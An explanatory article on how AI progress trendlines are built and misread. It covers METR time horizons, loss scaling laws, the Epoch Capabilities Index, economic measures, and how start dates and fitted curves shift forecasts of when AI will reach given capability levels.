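# Trendlines of AI progress: which quantity to plot, and the statistical errors to look for

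## How is an AI trendline made, and how should its log scale be read?

A trendline of AI progress is a line or curve fitted to measurements of AI systems plotted against their release dates. Analysts use trendlines to describe how fast the field has moved, and many extend them past the last data point to forecast when AI will reach some level. The best-known example is a chart from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It shows the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. On a logarithmic axis, the points rise in a roughly straight line from 2019 onwards, and a straight line on such an axis means exponential growth.

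### From measurements to a doubling time

The recipe is short. An analyst picks a quantity y and a set of systems for which someone has measured it. Often the set holds only the systems that were the best at their release, a practice known as a frontier filter. The analyst then takes the logarithm of each measurement and fits a straight line to the logarithms, with the release date t on the horizontal axis:

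log₂(y) = a + b·t

With t in years, b is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/b. If the line rises by 1.7 doublings a year, the doubling time is about 0.59 years, or seven months, and y grows about 3.2-fold every year. To make a forecast, the analyst extends the line and finds when it crosses a chosen level.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's chart, used this method. It reported a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days (METR has also published shorter doubling times for later starting dates). OpenAI's model o3, from April 2025, scored 110 minutes on the same measure. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, these would take 3.7 years, until about the end of 2028. Because o3 is above the fitted line,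 a forecast that starts from the line gives a later date. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

The arithmetic is the same whatever y is, and analysts have used four kinds of quantity. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it measures what developers put in. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule; METR's measure converts a benchmark result into human working time. Economic value is measured in money, such as the revenue that AI systems earn or the market price of the work they can do. Logarithms suit some of these quantities better than others, because compute can keep doubling for as long as someone pays for it, while a percentage score on a benchmark cannot exceed 100.

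### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives an AI system a 50% chance of success (or 80%, where METR states that level). Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task, and it is used only to measure difficulty. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than humans do, so the time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, though people often misread it that way.

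The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

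METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates. Errors in either the measured or the estimated times affect every later step. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

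The last step turns these passes and fails into one number per system. METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is now the human time for the task, and the fit finds the values of h and β that best match the system's record. The function σ(x) is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when x is zero. The chance of success is therefore one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that twenty near-copies do not count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

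The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. Rearranged, the formula gives odds of success of (h/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β = 4 and

t = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

With natural logarithms and β = 0.6, the factor (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. METR found a similar gap in March 2026 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, estimating its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour.

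Some critics think a 50% success rate is too low a bar for useful work. Raising the bar to 80% moves the line down a long way but barely changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with a doubling time of 204 days instead of 207. On a log scale, the two lines are nearly parallel and two to two and a half doublings apart, so the forecast date for any given task length is 14 to 18 months later at 80%.

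Because h comes from a curve fit, it can fall when a model's results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses the 50% mark at a longer task length. A 50% horizon describes success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

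### What a log scale shows and what it hides

On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 seconds is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a visible bend. An ordinary axis is worse for spotting such changes, because exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, and the point where it seems to take off depends on how the chart is cropped. The log scale also keeps the early data visible. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3's was some 3,300 times longer. On an ordinary axis with room for o3, the early models would all appear to be at zero.

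A log scale also makes large errors look small. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6's predecessor, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom. That is about 3.5 doublings, or two years of progress at a doubling time of seven months, but on a chart that spans seconds to days it is only a modest vertical bar. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also thought it pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 20% lead is about a quarter of a doubling, or less than two months on the trend, which is far inside the error bar.

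The slope is more reliable than any single point. If METR picked tasks that AI systems find easy for their length, every system's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would shift the whole line up without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues gave this as their reason for trusting the slope more than the level. The horizon also doubled almost twelve times from GPT-2 to o3, so an error of one doubling at either end changes the slope by less than a tenth. The slope is less certain at the top of the chart, where the suite has too few long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, and a fit that starts in 2024 or 2025 depends heavily on points in or near that range.

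### Loss against compute

Charts of loss usually plot it against training compute instead of time, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a very straight line, with loss L proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss requires multiplying the compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million.

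In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a casual reader of the famous scaling-law chart would never notice that the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a million-fold. The horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis about half of one, but both are stretched to make the line run from corner to corner. The line's steepness on the page therefore carries no information. Ord reads the scaling laws as evidence that returns are predictable but poor.

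The figure of a million needs a correction, though. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with a formula that would reach zero given unlimited compute, although they noted that the real curve has to flatten before then. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has some loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) separates this irreducible loss from the reducible loss, which a better model can remove. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord spoke of a million times the compute to halve the error "that's remaining". A listener could well take that to mean the reducible loss, for which the figure is far too high.

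Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the numbers to check this. They refitted data from an influential 2022 study of over 400 training runs and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The 1.82 is the irreducible loss. When a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, the other two terms shrink together, with a combined exponent of (0.348 × 0.366)/(0.348 + 0.366), or about 0.18. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 times the compute. The 2022 study's own fit has an exponent nearer 0.15, which makes it roughly 100 times. Meanwhile the total loss cannot fall below 1.82 on this fit, so once it is under 3.6 no amount of compute will halve it. The million-fold rule is too gloomy about the reducible loss and, close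 to the floor, too cheerful about the total.

Much of the gap between exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 comes from the choice of formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they leave out the irreducible term, and that the 2022 data also give about 0.05 without it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) similarly finds that, for six open models called Pythia, dropping the term changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the fit much worse. The correct line for total loss on a log-log chart is slightly curved, but the curve is hard to see over a limited range. Curves with an irreducible term have also forecast well. OpenAI fitted one to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

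Whether this is slow progress depends on how fast compute grows. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute rose about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together these give a twelvefold annual gain. At that pace, a factor of 50 to 100 takes under two years, and a factor of a million takes five and a half. Ord accepts that progress per year has been impressive even though progress per unit of compute has not. A common reply to the essay is that nobody wants low loss for its own sake, and that a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in useful ability. Ord largely agrees, noting that real-world value may scale much better than the technical measures.

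### Are equal distances equal gains?

METR's formula makes a similar assumption. It treats the difficulty of a task for an AI as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time, so that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted one shared curve for all 26 systems. They required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

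The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. A small improvement in ability can therefore raise a system's time horizon from one end of that flat stretch to the other. This means that equal distances on a log scale of time horizons are not equal gains in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

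Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been held out. The spline did better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the revised horizons for these systems lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis barely changes the recent end of the chart.

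It also does not test the trend. The fitting does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian write that the exponential growth "is entirely empirical and we do not challenge it here". They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. In effect, METR's straight-line formula measured ability on these tasks and expressed it in units of working time.

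The labels are therefore the weaker part of the chart. They are somewhat inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes. Above 30 hours the suite has no tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line; the curve might become flat again, or steep. A forecast of a one-month horizon depends on the relationship holding up to 167 hours, more than five times the length of the longest task anyone has used to fit it.

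## Which quantity should be plotted?

The best quantity to plot depends on the forecast. Someone planning power stations needs to know how much computing power AI developers will buy, while someone asking when AI could do a month's work unaided needs a measure of what AI systems can do. Many disputes about trendlines start when people use a measure suited to one forecast to make another.

### Training compute

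Training compute has a true zero and equal units, and it bears directly on forecasts of chips, electricity and cost. But it is an input, so a chart of compute leaves out whatever developers do to get more from each operation, and that omission can be large. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Outsiders had assumed far more, and some of these models advanced the frontier. Compute figures are more informative alongside a measure of results. Epoch AI combines the two to estimate how much of the gain in ability comes from extra compute and how much from better software.

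### Loss as a yardstick for limits

Loss is closer to ability, because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to limit AI development. He describes modern AI as mostly the harnessing of one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. His measure is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next token as someone guessing between two equally likely options. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits in terms of perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

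A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks perplexity is much better than compute for this purpose, since much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss may also be an early sign of abilities that nobody is testing for yet, but it cannot show which abilities those are. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be.

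The date is uncertain too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a note for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, and the pretraining loss does not measure the effects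 of this training.

OpenAI's models with nearly the same loss differ widely in capability. According to Faisal, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss (log-perplexity) between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on ability and no upper bound.

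In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured this gap for models that anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted their ECI scores to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because a cap would push developers to put more effort into the later stages of training.

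A cap would also be easy to game. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Even figures reported honestly are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better at predicting the text. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did. He also got much the same result from code, web text and other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve looks steep only because it comes from the company's own code. A common test set and unit would fix most of the comparison problem but wouldn't address reinforcement learning, so loss is a much better guide to the next pretrained model than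 to the next product.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Benchmarks test finished systems, so they do capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Their weakness is a narrow range. A weak model scores near zero on a hard test, a strong one scores near 100% on an easy test, and in neither case can the test separate better models from worse ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI to get round this. They fitted

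score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With α_b = 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%.

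The fit uses the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all 1,324 known scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If GPT-4 and a newer model share some benchmarks, and the newer model shares harder ones with GPT-5, the fit can place all three on one scale. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI's public version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

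A single number for overall capability hides specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A company choosing a coding model would therefore learn more from coding tests. The index is more useful for following the whole field over many years, because no single benchmark stays informative that long.

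The frontier models in this dataset gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, in a nearly straight line. Over the same years METR's time horizons rose exponentially, and people sometimes treat the two charts as rival accounts of AI progress. They agree. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon does the job of C and the logarithm of human working time does the job of D. A steady rise in C should therefore appear as a steady rise in the logarithm of the horizon, which is exponential growth in the horizon itself. Ho and colleagues checked this against METR's data and obtained

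time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, and so doubles about every four months. On the public scale, one doubling is worth roughly four and a half points. Someone who finds the ECI chart reassuring and the METR chart alarming is reacting to the axis.

### Do any of these scales have equal units?

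The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on which quantity is plotted. A sceptic would say that neither picture is right, because no current measure of AI has units that stand for equal amounts of ability. A gain of ten points on a maths exam, unlike a rise of one degree Celsius, does not represent the same increase everywhere on the scale, although the higher scorer is probably the better mathematician. If AI measures are like exam scores, they can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are, so they cannot show whether progress is accelerating or slowing.

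The problem takes a different form for each measure. Loss has a well-defined unit, but nobody has shown that equal falls in loss bring equal gains in ability. In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. That curve makes a rise in score from 50% to 88% count for twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%, and a curve of another shape would space the models differently. Time horizons are measured in real hours, but hours may not be a sensible measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. If hours are treated as amounts of ability, that one update added about seven hours of ability, more than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms removes this odd result, but it also removes the explosive growth. If logarithms were taken a second time, progress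 in the same data would appear to be slowing down.

The size of the apparent speed-up in 2024 depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up in an index made from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Sceptics say the ECI and METR's suite may share a distortion, because both rely on simple tasks for early models and multi-step problems for later ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024 and are especially good at multi-step problems.

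Some evidence suggests that more than a change of tests was involved. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models steepened in 2024, while the trend for Anthropic's did not steepen until late 2025. Anthropic's models were in the same range of scores in 2024, so both trends should have steepened around then if the scale had only become more sensitive above a certain score. The difference fits a change in training that the two companies made at different times, though it doesn't rule out that the tests favor reasoning models in particular.

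A scale without equal units can still be used for forecasting if past progress on it was regular and it can be linked to something people care about. The ECI does fairly well on both counts. Ho and colleagues fitted it without using release dates, so the method did not force the frontier to rise in a straight line. They estimated the link to time horizons from about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. This is decent evidence that the index can predict how a new model will do on METR's tasks.

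The sceptical argument is right about claims that compare rates of progress, but it has little force against predictions of when a model will reach a given level. "AI ability is growing twice as fast as before" has no clear meaning until someone names the scale, and Ivanov's estimate that a cap would halve progress is likewise an estimate in ECI points. "A model with a horizon of 100 hours will appear by a certain date" doesn't require a scale with equal units, and a reader can check it when the date comes. A forecaster who missed the 2024 bend in the trend will predict too late a date whichever scale they use.

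### Human time, reliability and other kinds of work

Other critics attack the link between time horizons and useful ability. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but reject its vertical axis, because how long a task takes a person depends on many things besides difficulty. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer or in an unfamiliar script. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years. Marcus and Davis think one could probably assemble two sets of tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 got half of each right. GPT-4's published horizon of about four minutes would then depend on which tasks METR chose.

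METR's own research supports part of this. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and separately to Tesla's self-driving system. In tests of video understanding, video length had little to do with whether a model answered correctly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Human working time did predict difficulty well on METR's own suite and on a set of competitive programming problems, so the axis is sound for the kind of work METR tests, apart from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Even there, length may be a proxy for specialist knowledge. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's long tasks need far more of it than its short ones. If so, the chart can still predict results on similar tasks, but it would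 be a poor guide to work that is long but easy.

The cross-domain results also bear on the complaint that software is not general ability:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon, early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest maths, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

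Software was therefore typical of intellectual tasks and far ahead of computer use. A 50-fold gap is less than six doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. If growth rates are similar, moving from one kind of work to another changes the date of a forecast by a few years but not its direction. Growth rates can differ a lot, though, as they did for self-driving. METR also included few domains with short horizons, and none that resembled nursing or management, so we can't tell from these results whether the slowest kinds of work will catch up.

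The other main complaint is about reliability. In May 2026, when METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure dependable work. Kwa and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 80% makes only a modest difference to the date at which the trend reaches a given task length. Stricter thresholds make a much larger difference. On its original task suite, METR found that the odds of success fell on average by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of task length. At that rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to about 3.2 hours at 80%, half an hour at 95% and five minutes at 99%. The 99% line would run between seven and eight doublings below the 50% line, a delay of about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months.

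The formula is less reliable for those last figures. At 99%, a few badly specified tasks or careless slips can decide the result, and Marcus is right that there are no good data at that level. How much reliability matters depends on the job. A programmer who can check an AI's work in ten minutes gains a lot from a system that succeeds half the time on day-long tasks, but a firm that sends the output straight to customers may gain nothing.

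### Economic value and work inside companies

Measures of economic value avoid much of this, because customers and employers apply their own standards of difficulty and reliability. Economic value also has a natural unit, money. But revenue and productivity depend on prices, habits and how quickly organisations change, so they can lag well behind what AI systems can do. They are suitable for forecasting jobs and markets, but would rise too late to serve as a warning of dangerous abilities.

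The result also depends on which stage between effort and value someone measures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, while downloads did not rise to match. A chart of code written would show output nearly tripling. Downloads would show much less growth, but they are closer to what an economic forecast is about.

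Some benchmarks try to measure value directly by using paid work as tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of online jobs an AI system can complete. In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on it, and perhaps under 10%. A score that low would be compatible with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks, because the two tests sample different work and use different standards of success.

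The most direct challenge to the METR chart comes from data on how AI companies use their own systems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he estimated by converting ECI scores into METR's measure, all at 80% success. For the best model available on September 1, 2026, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

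These ratios overstate the gap between benchmarks and real work because they compare the strongest model anywhere with the models the two companies were using. When Naam matched the models, the benchmark-based estimates were still 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. That gap equals a little over five doublings, so if it stays constant, real work trails the benchmark trend by about 21 months at four months per doubling, or about three years at seven.

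Naam lists three objections. The ECI may not be the right measure to convert from. The conversion is weakest for horizons of a day or more, where METR considers even its direct measurements unreliable. Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which could explain the step from about 40 to over 100, but not the gap that remains when the models are the same.

The third objection is that some requests in real workplaces are impossible. Suppose 15% of requests are. To reach 80% overall, a system would have to succeed on 94% of the rest. If the odds of success again fall 1.8-fold with each doubling of task length, the impossible requests alone would make the system's measured 80% horizon about five times shorter. We can't tell how much of Naam's gap this explains without knowing the true share of impossible requests.

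Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of the METR chart. If the gap is widening, the slope is wrong, and forecast errors would grow every year. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for that, especially as staff may give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate.

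Data from Anthropic would help settle the matter, but little of it is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

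## How much do the start date and the fitted curve change the forecast?

METR has published several doubling times for its chart, and the longest is more than twice the shortest. Its January 2026 update gave 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that the best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

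Suppose someone wants to know when AI will reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Months to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 40 | March 2030 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 27 | February 2029 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 22 | October 2028 |
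| 89 days | Since 2024 | 18 | May 2028 |

Few other choices in the analysis matter as much as the start date and the fitted curve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the human completion times in several ways, such as allowing for failed human attempts. These adjustments changed the horizons considerably, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

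The start date explains only part of the gap. On METR's original tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 shortened the doubling time from 196 days to 165. The rest of the fall, from 165 to 131, came mostly from a new task set. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering early points and raising late ones makes the fitted line steeper. METR considers the new tasks better overall but thinks they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

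### When is a later start date justified?

A later start date is cherry-picking if the analyst chose it because it gave a steep line. It is reasonable if something changed at that date and the analyst can identify the change without looking at the chart. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a good candidate, because developers also began putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which is a reason to expect a different slope afterwards.

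The usual statistical check is to fit one line to all the data, then fit two lines that meet or jump at the suspected break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this in 1960, but it assumes the date of the break was fixed in advance. If the analyst has tried every date and kept the best one, the test gives false positives far too often. Donald Andrews showed in 1993 that the threshold for a single changing coefficient should then be more than twice as high.

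Epoch AI compared eight curves more directly, by testing how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. The curves included a single straight line, a line with one break, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index). The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up more strongly than it supports any particular date or rate.

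The growth of a total can also accelerate when none of its components is growing at a faster rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies looks straight on a log chart, yet grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster, even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

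The time-horizon scale could also produce a false break, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A window that opens in 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, within that stretch. But the speed-up persists above 30 minutes. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

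### Twice as fast as when?

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much a growth figure can depend on the baseline. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

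METR suggests two possible explanations for that fall. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The choice of baseline may also explain part of it. OpenAI's trend steepened more than a year before Anthropic's, so March 2024 to October 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic and a fast one for OpenAI. Some of the 1.9 could come from Anthropic making a change that others had made a year earlier.

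The baseline is also easy to lose track of when a claim is repeated. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That baseline, November 2025, is on the fast side of METR's dividing line.

The pace of progress may have changed, or the scores may have jumped only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and the same slope before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and notes that the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In a forecast, a jump worth six months of progress brings every later date forward by six months, while a doubled slope halves the remaining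 wait.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The best-known example of a short window giving a misleading slope is OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its chart had about fifteen systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and compute had risen more than 300,000-fold between those two.

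*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems going back to the 1950s. It reports that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after it. Over five years, doubling every six months gives a thousandfold increase, and doubling every 3.4 months gives about a 200,000-fold increase.

The two studies differ mainly in their endpoints. Researchers trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, and the next few years included a one-off move to large clusters of chips. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for 2017. A line through fifteen points that runs from a small system to a very large one will be steep. Sevilla and colleagues used more systems and four more years of data, so neither endpoint had as much influence on the slope.

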